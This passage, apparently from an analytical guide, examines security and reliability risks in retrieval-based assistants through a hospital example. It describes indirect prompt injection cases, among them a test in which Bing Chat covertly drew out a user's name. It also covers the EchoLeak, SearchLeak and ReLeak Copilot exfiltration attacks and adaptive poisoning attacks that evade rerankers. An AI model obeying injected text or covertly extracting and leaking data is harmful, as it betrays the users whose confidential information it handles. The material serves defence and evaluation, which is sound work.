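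Injected commands are harder to block because developers train models to follow instructions, and users sometimes want them to follow instructions in a document. A nurse might ask the assistant to write a handover note by following the steps in the hospital's policy, and a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would fail at this. Developers also train models to resist injected commands, and some designs try to separate data from instructions, but neither fully solves the problem.

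Early products also failed to check the text their models retrieved. When Greshake and colleagues ran their tests, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed certain forbidden prompts. The same kind of prompt worked when the model read it on a web page, because the filter covered only user input.

### What an attacker can make the system do

A manipulated output is an answer, refusal, disclosure or action that an outsider has steered through retrieved text. The table sorts these outputs by effect.

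| Effect | Hospital example | What the assistant must be able to do | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | It gives the pump's running time as eight hours instead of four | Answer questions | A nurse who opens the manual |
| Refusal | It says it has no information about pump batteries | Answer questions | Possibly nobody, since it looks like a gap in the documents |
| Disclosure | A patient's details reach an outside web server | Read confidential text and cause a request to the internet | Network staff, if they log outgoing requests |
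| Unwanted action | It emails the ward a message that the attacker devised | Send messages or operate other software | The recipients, after the event |

Greshake and colleagues instead sort attacks by threat: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Their scheme suits security specialists who want to anticipate attackers. Buyers usually learn what the system did long before they learn why, if they ever do, so sorting attacks by effect is easier for them.

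An attack's effect doesn't show which method was used. Injections can cause all four effects, while false statements mostly cause false answers. But a false statement can lead to a disclosure if the assistant acts on it. Suppose a planted shift list gives an outsider's email address for the kidney specialist on call. If a nurse asks the assistant to send that doctor a patient's results, they go to the outsider, even though the list contains no command.

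The harm an attack can do depends heavily on what the assistant can do besides answer. If it only displays text, a staff member still has to act on that text. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that a manipulated chatbot can produce an embarrassing response, whereas a manipulated agent can take harmful action. This understates the danger of a manipulated chatbot in a hospital, where a nurse who trusts the wrong running time for a pump could be halfway between wards when it stops.

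An assistant that displays images can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. To show an image, the user's browser requests it from a web address, which can contain extra text. An injected instruction can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes a patient's name. The browser sends the name to that server when it requests the image, and the user may see nothing unusual.

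Checking permissions during retrieval doesn't stop this kind of leak. The nurse is entitled to read the patient's record, so the system correctly places it in the context. The leak is possible because the same context also contains an outsider's text. The more an employee is allowed to see, the more an attacker can gain from an instruction that reaches that employee's assistant.

Links and web searches can transmit data in the same way, and the model may work out the details itself. In one test, Greshake and colleagues used an injected page to tell Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion. A researcher played the user and asked about the weather. The chatbot asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether they wrote under their own name. Once it had the name, the chatbot offered a link with a "special code" based on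 that name. The injected text had not suggested any of these tactics.

An attack can spread if the model has permission to send email. In one of the researchers' own applications, a model read an email containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the injection to them. Other assistants could then read it. An attack can also survive a reset if the model has a memory. In another test, a model saved part of the injected text to its notes before the researchers reset the model. It behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read the notes and resumed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

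The applications were mock-ups with prepared content, the models date from 2023, and the paper reports examples rather than success rates. The code-completion attack was also much less effective in larger programs. The experiments therefore show that each effect is possible, but not how often an attacker would succeed against a current product.

### Three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, chats and files. An attacker can add text to these sources by emailing an employee, which requires only the employee's address.

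In June 2025, the research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that used instructions placed in an email. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever could select part of the email, and the instructions in it made the model put confidential text from the context into an image address. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open the email.

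EchoLeak got past several defences. The email's instructions were worded as if for its human recipient, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection detector. Microsoft also limited which sites Copilot could load images from, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft service that passed requests on to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the disclosure, and said it knew of no customer who had lost data.

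SearchLeak, a June 2026 attack that Varonis Threat Labs found in Copilot's enterprise search, required one click. The French article *Une vulnérabilité critique de Microsoft 365 Copilot permet aux pirates de voler* explains that it combined prompt injection with other flaws, including a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. The attack could expose emails, calendar entries, confidential files and one-time login codes. The codes are especially valuable because a thief might use them to enter other systems. The data left through Microsoft's search engine, according to Okemwa's *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (2026).

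SearchLeak is a borderline case of indirect injection because the victim's click starts the attack. Greshake and colleagues have a category for attacks that trick users into entering the malicious text themselves, and SearchLeak seems closer to that than to a planted document. Dutch IT Channel's *Kritiek zero-daylek in Microsoft 365 Copilot gedicht* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Underhill's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes a possible theft rather than a confirmed one.

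The most recent case, ReLeak, became public on 3 December 2026. Cato AI Labs had found three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, each starting with an unread email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists an image address, a link to a saved file, and code as the routes for sending data out. Microsoft's documentation said Copilot's sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no real-world attacks.

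Researchers built the ReLeak attacks and published after the repairs. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, doesn't make that clear, and the article calls ReLeak a "campaign", which suggests criminals at work.

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the team that exposed ReLeak had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and now complains that "too little progress has been made." The earlier flaw is presumably EchoLeak, since Cato bought the company behind Aim Labs in 2025. The complaint is partly justified, because both attacks begin with an unread email and can send data out through an image address. Microsoft's repairs blocked particular ways for data to leave, but an outsider's text could still share a context with company secrets. When a supplier says it has patched a flaw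 like this, a buyer should ask whether the patch keeps outside text and secrets apart or only blocks one way for data to leave.

Copilot probably features so often here because it is popular and gets a lot of attention from researchers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis found another flaw in August 2026, CoSnitch, which involved malicious links and lasting changes to Copilot's memory. Noma Security's demonstration against Google's Gemini shows that the problem isn't confined to Microsoft.

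### What the incident records show

OWASP ranks the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its classifiers sorted the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. ReversingLabs reports that the practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

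Prompt injection came first in both the vote and the final ranking for OWASP's list of LLM risks. It would have fallen outside the top ten if ranked by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's category also includes commands that users type themselves, so injections through retrieved documents can account for only part of that low incident count.

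| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

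OWASP thinks the record understates the risk. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it argues in its report. OWASP calls this the "defense effect", according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. The explanation covers two situations. If defences stop the attacks, the low count is accurate and injection would become common only where protection is weak. But the count is too low if attacks succeed and nobody records them.

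Some security failures may go unreported. A company that loses data through its own assistant may not find out, and if it does, it has little incentive to publicise the details. Vulnerability databases mainly cover widely used products, so a flaw in one hospital's custom-built assistant would probably not appear.

How the incidents were classified may also matter. EchoLeak, for example, fits equally well under prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. If the classifiers gave each incident only one label, the disclosure category may include many injections. Poisoned retrieval results can fall under a third category, "vector and embedding weaknesses", which SC Media lists ninth.

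Alternatively, practitioners may overestimate the risk, and some of them have a commercial interest in it. Wilson, who co-led the ranking, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) advises readers of Wilson's commentary to keep both roles in mind. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced sponsors including WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell protection for AI systems. The ranking may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want evidence beyond the vote.

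The claim that defences keep the count of injections low is also hard to disprove, because a low count is taken as evidence that the defences work, while a high one would have shown that injection is dangerous. Vulnerability databases also include flaws that researchers found before anyone exploited them, such as EchoLeak. Good defences hide these published flaws less than they hide attempted attacks, yet prompt injection still missed the top ten. Comparing well-defended and poorly defended assistants would help settle the question, because injections should be common in the poorly defended ones if OWASP is right.

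Neither reading gives the hospital a probability for its own assistant. If the assistant reads outside email and can send requests to the internet, the Copilot cases are a better guide than the incident count, because they show complete routes from an outsider's message to stolen data. First place on OWASP's list is little guide to the risk if the assistant answers only from policies that three people can edit and cannot contact anything outside.

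Misinformation has the widest gap in the ranking, in the opposite direction, because practitioners worried about it far less than its place in the incident record would justify. OWASP defines it as wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a decision. Its causes include invented facts, ambiguous questions and biased data, none of which requires an attacker.

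## Retrieval errors that need no attacker

An assistant can mislead a nurse even when every document in its store is genuine and nobody has tampered with the search. Retrieval errors fall into five kinds, excluding access-control failures that show text to people who aren't entitled to it.

| Error | Hospital example | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the store | Nobody has loaded the manual for a pump that arrived last month | The list of documents to load |
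| Present but not found | The manual says "internal power source", not "battery", and its chunk ranks 30th when k is 5 | The retriever and reranker |
| Out of date | The system retrieves a transfer policy that the policy office has since replaced | Version records |
| Contradicted | The manual gives a running time of four hours, and a ward's own guide gives six | The owners of the two documents |
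| Cut off from a condition | The retrieved chunk contains the rule on moving patients with pumps, but the exception for newborns is in the next chunk | The way the software splits documents |

Sometimes the model receives the right text and still answers incorrectly. If the context gives four hours and the assistant answers eight, better search won't help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer whose assistant wrongly says that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. The clause excluding such damage may never have reached the context, because chunking split it, the ranking placed it too low or an access filter withheld it, or it may have been there and the model failed to use it. The officer sees the same wrong answer in each case, but who has to fix it depends on the cause.

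### Measuring the search and the answer

A tester can measure the search separately from the answer. Recall at k is the share of the helpful chunks in the store that appear in the top k results, and precision at k is the share of those results that are helpful.

recall at k = helpful chunks in the top k / all helpful chunks in the store

precision at k = helpful chunks in the top k / k

Suppose four chunks in the store help to answer a question about pump batteries. If the top five results include three of them, recall at 5 is 75% and precision at 5 is 60%. Raising k to 10 might bring in the fourth, which would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 40%.

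Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. If an answer makes five claims and the retrieved text supports four, its faithfulness is 80%.

These measures miss some errors. Testers can't use recall to detect a missing manual, because recall is undefined when the store contains no helpful chunk. An answer that repeats a withdrawn policy word for word scores 100% on faithfulness, while a correct answer drawn from the model's own parameters may score zero. Testers therefore also need an answer key written by someone who knows which policies are in force.

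*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a rule for tracing a wrong answer. If the necessary text did not reach the context, the search failed, even if the answer is faithful to the text that did. If the necessary text was there but faithfulness is low, the model failed. If the text was there and faithfulness is adequate, the answer key or the automated judge is probably wrong, and a person should check. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to the model, and left 34 undecided. It matched the cause planted in the simulation 91% of the time. Real cases will be messier because the scores usually come from another language model, which also makes mistakes.

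### Which improvement pays most

Overall accuracy depends on how often the evidence reaches the model and on what the model does with and without it. Let r be the share of questions for which the evidence reaches the context, a the model's accuracy when it has the evidence, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the system finds the evidence 90% of the time, and the model is right 95% of the time with it and 20% without it, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%.

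| Change | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 87.5% |
| Halve the search failures | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 | 91.25% |
| Halve the misreadings | 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 89.75% |
| Improve guessing without evidence from 20% to 30% | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 88.5% |
| Halve the search failures, but double the misreadings | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 | 86.5% |

Improving reading (a) by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to accuracy, slightly more than the 0.75 points from the same improvement in search (r). But search has more room to improve here, so perfect search would add 7.5 points, compared with 4.5 for perfect reading.

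An integrator can cause the problem in the last row just by raising k, the number of chunks retrieved. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more chunks kept increasing the chance of including the evidence, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then declined. If a supplier reports only that recall has gone up, the assistant's answers may still have become worse.

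A refusal also lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. In the original example, 12.5 of every 100 answers are wrong, and 8 of those come from questions without evidence. If the model declined all such questions, wrong answers would fall to 4.5 per 100. Accuracy would also fall, to 85.5%, because the model would lose two lucky guesses. The model that declines is still probably the better assistant for a nurse with a patient on a pump.

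### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to get commercial RAG products, some sold with the promise of "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products on 202 legal questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely said that a source supported a claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

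The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, so they could suggest causes. An answer could have more than one.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete answers, including refusals | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving an inapplicable source | 38% | 23% | 34% |
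| Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Westlaw's tool often found suitable documents and then misread them, so better search would have helped it less than it would have helped Lexis+ AI. The causes of errors vary as much in other systems. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 failed answers about technical documentation by cause, and search failures were noticeable but not dominant. The model also added unsupported statements, left things out, or got an exact command or version number wrong. A buyer can't assume that the numbers in the worked example apply to a particular product.

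The tools have changed since 2024, but newer tests still find many errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the rules that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules. Its answers also depended on how the researchers asked: switching from a survey of all states to three states at a time changed 12 of 24 answers. The researchers had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw AI to fit its 300-character limit, which may have lowered its accuracy.

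A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped to build, scored 83%. The team checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were real rules that government attorneys had left out of the answer key. With these corrections, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The team didn't fully correct the commercial tools' scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the 92%, but a partial check suggests that few of Westlaw's apparent false alarms were real rules.

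STARA's remaining errors include several kinds from the hospital's list. STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules that some states set in regulations. A keyword filter removed some provisions with unusual wording before the model could read them. STARA also relied on provisions that were still in the legal code but no longer applied, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000.

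### Medical questions

The closest evidence to the hospital's situation comes from medicine, and it is mixed. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged each stage of a typical RAG system on 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. The passages covered 40.7% of the facts a good answer needed.

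Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The experts judged 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62% with it. When the necessary evidence was missing, the models tended to omit facts they had supplied without retrieval. In a later test, rewriting the queries and filtering out irrelevant passages improved on ordinary RAG for all nine models, but the two strongest still did no better than without retrieval.

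Other studies found large benefits. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested GPT-4o-mini on German guidelines for diseases of the brain's blood vessels. The model answered 20.0% of questions correctly on its own and 57.6% with retrieval. The remaining errors came mainly from failure to find the relevant text. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, access to a German surgical guideline cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge. Weaker models gained the most.

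The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A strong model learns a lot of general medicine in training, so mediocre passages can harm its answers more than they help. Its training covers far less about one national guideline, and nothing about the hospital's rule on spare batteries unless the rule is public. The hospital therefore has little choice but to use retrieval for questions about its own policies, and when a search fails, the model has almost no other information to use.

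### Answering without enough text

The model's behavior after a failed search therefore matters a great deal. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 115 difficult examples, where it matched human labels 93% of the time, and then had it sort the questions in three public collections by this standard.

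When the context was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined to answer. Retrieval also made them decline less often. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is welcome, because retrieval supplied many answers. But related text also seemed to prompt the models to answer even when it didn't contain the answer.

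The models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, sometimes because they had learned the answer in training and sometimes by guessing between two options. A rule that blocks every answer without sufficient context would block these correct answers too. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence instead raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. A stricter rule makes more sense for private hospital policies, where models would get fewer answers right without sufficient context.

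Text can be sufficient under this definition without being true. A withdrawn policy that clearly answers the nurse's question, for example, counts as sufficient context.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested how commercial products behave when the store lacks the answer. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai and asked 1,000 factual questions three times each. The store lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. Google's product answered these anyway in 98.1% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's in 16.7%. Across the whole set, all three products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they gave an answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have distinguished them.

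The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and with only 18 questions, the gap between the two lowest rates means little. Google's product also ran on one of its lighter models. The difference between 98% and about 20% is still too large to dismiss for these reasons. Caution also led CustomGPT.ai's product to decline 11.1% of all questions, although the store could answer most of the questions it declined.

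To account for both kinds of mistake, the researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer. If a system is right with probability p, answering earns it p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 80%. A hospital could choose a heavier penalty for questions about drug doses than for questions about parking.

Some newer models still answer when they should abstain. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several legal rulings it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, the correct ruling was not listed, so the right choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models, including small ones from the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families, still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of these items. This was a multiple-choice test without retrieval, and the models ran with little or no reasoning,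 so the rates don't apply directly to a full assistant.

### Why search misses text that is there

A system that represents each chunk with a single embedding can't rank chunks in every possible combination. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a bound on this. Let n be the number of chunks, d the number of entries in each embedding, and 2γ the margin by which the right chunks must outscore the rest. If some question can retrieve every possible set of k chunks, then

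C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chunks from n. Once the number of combinations exceeds the right-hand side, some sets of chunks can't come out on top for any question, however someone words it.

With 100,000 chunks, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 42 entries. Current embeddings have hundreds or thousands, so a hospital's system would meet this minimum. In practice, though, embedding models fail well before they reach the limit set by the formula. The researchers wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and asked simple questions such as "who likes X?", each with two correct descriptions. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in the top 100.

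By design, the test requires an unusually large number of combinations, and most hospital questions are easier. The hospital is more likely to have trouble with questions that combine unrelated conditions, such as which devices need a battery check and can't go near an MRI scanner.

Exact word matching came close to a perfect score on the same test. But on a version with 46 descriptions, its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, while one embedding model's fell by 39%. Word matching would have the same problem if a nurse typed "battery" and the manual said "internal power source". Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker, answered all 1,000 questions about the 46 descriptions correctly. That supports combining the methods, although a reranker can only reorder the chunks the first search found.

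### Genuine documents that no longer apply

When an organisation replaces a policy, similarity search can rank the old version above the new one because the two may look almost identical. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question, so their ranking is close to arbitrary.

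The replacement may instead look nothing like the original. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The original warning ranks high because it uses the same words as the question, while the release note announcing the repair uses different words and ranks 420th out of about 2,300 documents. Across three collections, Bacellar measured how often the top five results supported the right answer without leaving out a document that replaced one of them. Embedding search did this for 27% of questions on security warnings, 17% on overruled US Supreme Court cases and 6% on drug records. Adding a second search for later documents about the same product, case or drug raised the figures to 98%, 93% and 77%.

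Once an outdated document reaches the context, the model often follows it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice had changed, in medicine, law, software and platform rules. They took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then gave it a genuine but outdated document. In one experiment, these documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document. Stronger models are also vulnerable. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong when given one outdated document per question, after previously answering them correctly.

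Nobody planted the documents, so this is not knowledge poisoning, despite the paper's title. The result is a problem for integrators, who often tell the model to rely on the retrieved text so that it won't invent things. That instruction helps when the documents are current, but it makes outdated documents more harmful.

Adding dates to the documents helped little. Four models received the same text with two different dates for the question, one before the advice changed and one after, and their answers barely changed. With a prompt that stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the two larger models switched to the new answer in 47 to 50 of 50 cases. A publication date on the hospital's old transfer policy is therefore a weak safeguard. The policy office would do better to record the day the policy stopped applying.

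### The limits of citations

A citation lets the nurse check an answer, but a source can be real and relevant yet no longer in force. In one answer Magesh and colleagues examined, Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching vehicles as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and dealt with vehicle searches would have missed the error.

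Westlaw's tool erred differently, sometimes stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out those it had marked as bad law. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that could have alerted readers to the error, making the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

A citation may also fail to support the claim. A public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. The tracker covers AI tools of every kind, so this is not an error rate for RAG. In the medical study, Kim and colleagues found that only 41% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant. Yet statements citing irrelevant passages were factual 95% of the time, compared with 97% for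 those citing relevant ones. For a capable model on familiar medical topics, a poor citation is weak evidence that the statement is false.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source supports it for the right jurisdiction and date, among other conditions. The hospital equivalent would be to check that the policy says what the answer says, is still in force, and covers this pump and this kind of patient. A nurse can check the wording by opening the document, but will find it much harder to tell whether a newer policy exists unless the assistant shows the policy's current status beside the link.

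### When an accident becomes a security matter

*ContextNest* (2026) uses the name "stale-version attack" for a failure in which a search index includes old versions of documents and returns them alongside the current ones. This can happen without an attacker. It is useful to distinguish such errors from attacks, although an outsider can exploit an error they did not cause.

Suppose an old policy let the IT help desk reset a password after a caller gave a staff number, but the new policy requires the help desk to call back first. If the assistant still retrieves the old policy, someone with a stolen staff number can phone the help desk and exploit the assistant's outdated advice without any access to the document store. A document that staff have deleted but that remains in the index creates the same risk.

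A gap in the store also makes knowledge poisoning easier. If the hospital hasn't loaded the manual for a new pump, a false page about the pump's battery is more likely to be retrieved, and no other text contradicts it. An attacker with access to the assistant could find such gaps by asking questions and noting which ones it declines. This is a reason to watch for outsiders who ask long runs of questions, but not a good reason to make the assistant guess, since guesses would mislead staff every day.

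Errors about software patches can affect security directly. In Bacellar's test, GPT-4o-mini with ordinary embedding search said that a software flaw had no patch for 39% of questions where a patch existed. The second search cut this to 16%. A hospital technician who believes such an answer may leave a device exposed to a flaw that attackers can read about in public warnings.

The hospital's staff will usually notice a retrieval error before they know whether anyone could exploit it. A report that the assistant quoted an old menu can wait for the next update, but a report that it quoted an old rule on passwords, drug access or patient identity should go to the security team as well as the policy office, even if the cause turns out to be a file someone forgot to remove.

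## Does the risk come from the integration or from the model?

A false page about pump batteries, a command hidden in an email and a withdrawn transfer policy all reach the nurse through parts that the integrator chose and connected. This suggests an argument that most of the risk lies in the integration and little of it in the language model:

- The model answers from the text in its context.
- The model cannot verify who wrote that text.
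- The integrator decides what text the model receives and what its output can do.
- A buyer's exposure therefore depends mainly on the integration.

Xu and colleagues similarly argue that neither training a model well nor scanning for injected commands by itself stops someone from poisoning the store, manipulating the search or extracting private documents. They accept that either measure can limit the harm once hostile text has reached the model. If this argument is right, a hospital would be wrong to compare suppliers mainly by the model they use.

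### How well the premises hold

Models rely heavily on their context. Even GPT-5.5 usually abandoned a correct medical answer when given an outdated document. But a context usually contains several passages, and when they conflict, the answer depends partly on the model. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer only about half the time when a single PoisonedRAG passage appeared among genuine ones.

The best-supported claim is that a model cannot verify who wrote a passage. Text that names the policy office as its author looks the same whoever typed it, and if the integrator's software attaches source labels, the model cannot verify those either. A model can also be good at resisting injected commands and still accept false claims of authority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an outside test of injected commands, but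 also reports that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. The second finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not from a test with retrieved documents.

The integrator only partly controls what the system retrieves. It can choose which websites and mailboxes to connect, but not what other people write there, and an agentic assistant chooses some of its own searches. The integrator also usually chooses the model, so if the model follows every instruction it finds in retrieved text, that is partly an integration failure.

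Even if all three premises were true without exception, they would not justify the word "mainly". Justifying it requires knowing how much of the risk comes from each source, which has to be tested with experiments that keep the language model fixed and change the system around it.

### The same model in a different pipeline

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, attacked six language models in a simple system that retrieved whole documents, then in one that split documents into chunks and reranked the results. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% in the first system to 13% in the second. Joint-GCG, an attack that tunes its text against the retriever and the language model together, fell from 94% to 32%.

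The choice of model made much less difference than the pipeline. In the simple system, PoisonedRAG's success rates on the six models were within 8 percentage points of each other. Changing the pipeline lowered the rate by 73 to 79 points on each model. This is the best experimental support for the argument that the risk comes from the integration.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the reranker alone in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. They added five poisoned documents for each of 500 questions, retrieved 100 candidates and had a reranker keep the top five. With Llama3-8B as the language model, the reranker cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 73% to 35% and that of one version of CorruptRAG from 86% to 3%. Accuracy on questions without an attack rose slightly, from 33% to 37%.

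Both teams then designed adaptive attacks, which are built to get past a known defence. Nie and colleagues' attack, CRCP, makes each part of a document persuasive on its own, so the attack works wherever the software splits the document. Yang and colleagues' simpler version, P²A, needs no inside knowledge and presents the falsehood as a direct, confident answer in the style of an encyclopedia. Their stronger version, P³A, also alters about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score, which requires access to the reranker or a similar public model.

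| Change to the system | Language model | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking and reranking added (Nie and colleagues) | GPT-4o | PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| | | Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| | | CRCP (adaptive) | 93% | 92% |
| Reranker added (Yang and colleagues) | Llama3-8B | PoisonedRAG | 73% | 35% |
| | | CorruptRAG | 86% | 3% |
| | | P²A (adaptive) | 92% | 63% |
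| | | P³A (adaptive) | 82% | 72% |

These figures are for Natural Questions. Across all three question sets and all six models, CRCP succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline, and four published defences lowered that rate only to between 65% and 86%. The large falls therefore apply to attackers who didn't know about the reranker. Reranking is common, so a serious attacker would assume it is there.

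The studies differ on how much protection is left after that. P²A still lost 29 points to the reranker, while CRCP lost almost nothing. Yang and colleagues gave their reranker advantages that a supplier's may lack. They trained it on 1,000 ordinary questions from the same collection and added the target question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the benefit of copying the question into a poisoned passage.

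Nie and colleagues' explanation for the failure of older attacks also needs some caution. They compare the similarity between the question q and a document's best chunk c with the similarity between the question and the whole document D:

signal retention = highest s(q, c) among the chunks of D / s(q, D)

With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP, and reranking tended to remove chunks below about 0.70. The low PoisonedRAG figure is puzzling, because its passages open with the question itself, which normally fits within 128 characters. Even the largest chunks tested, at 512 characters, were much shorter than the 500-token chunks in the cardiology system described earlier, which could hold a whole PoisonedRAG passage. In a hospital system with chunks of that size, splitting would probably do little against short passages, and any protection would have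 to come from the reranker.

### A different model in the same pipeline

An attack through a document has to reach the context and then influence the model. If r is the probability that the hostile text reaches the context and f is the probability that the model then does what the attacker wants, the attack succeeds with probability

success = r × f

If r is 90% and f is 70%, the attack succeeds 63% of the time, and halving either number halves the result. Because the two numbers are multiplied, the 63% can't be meaningfully divided between the integration and the model. It is more useful for a buyer to ask who can lower each number, and by how much.

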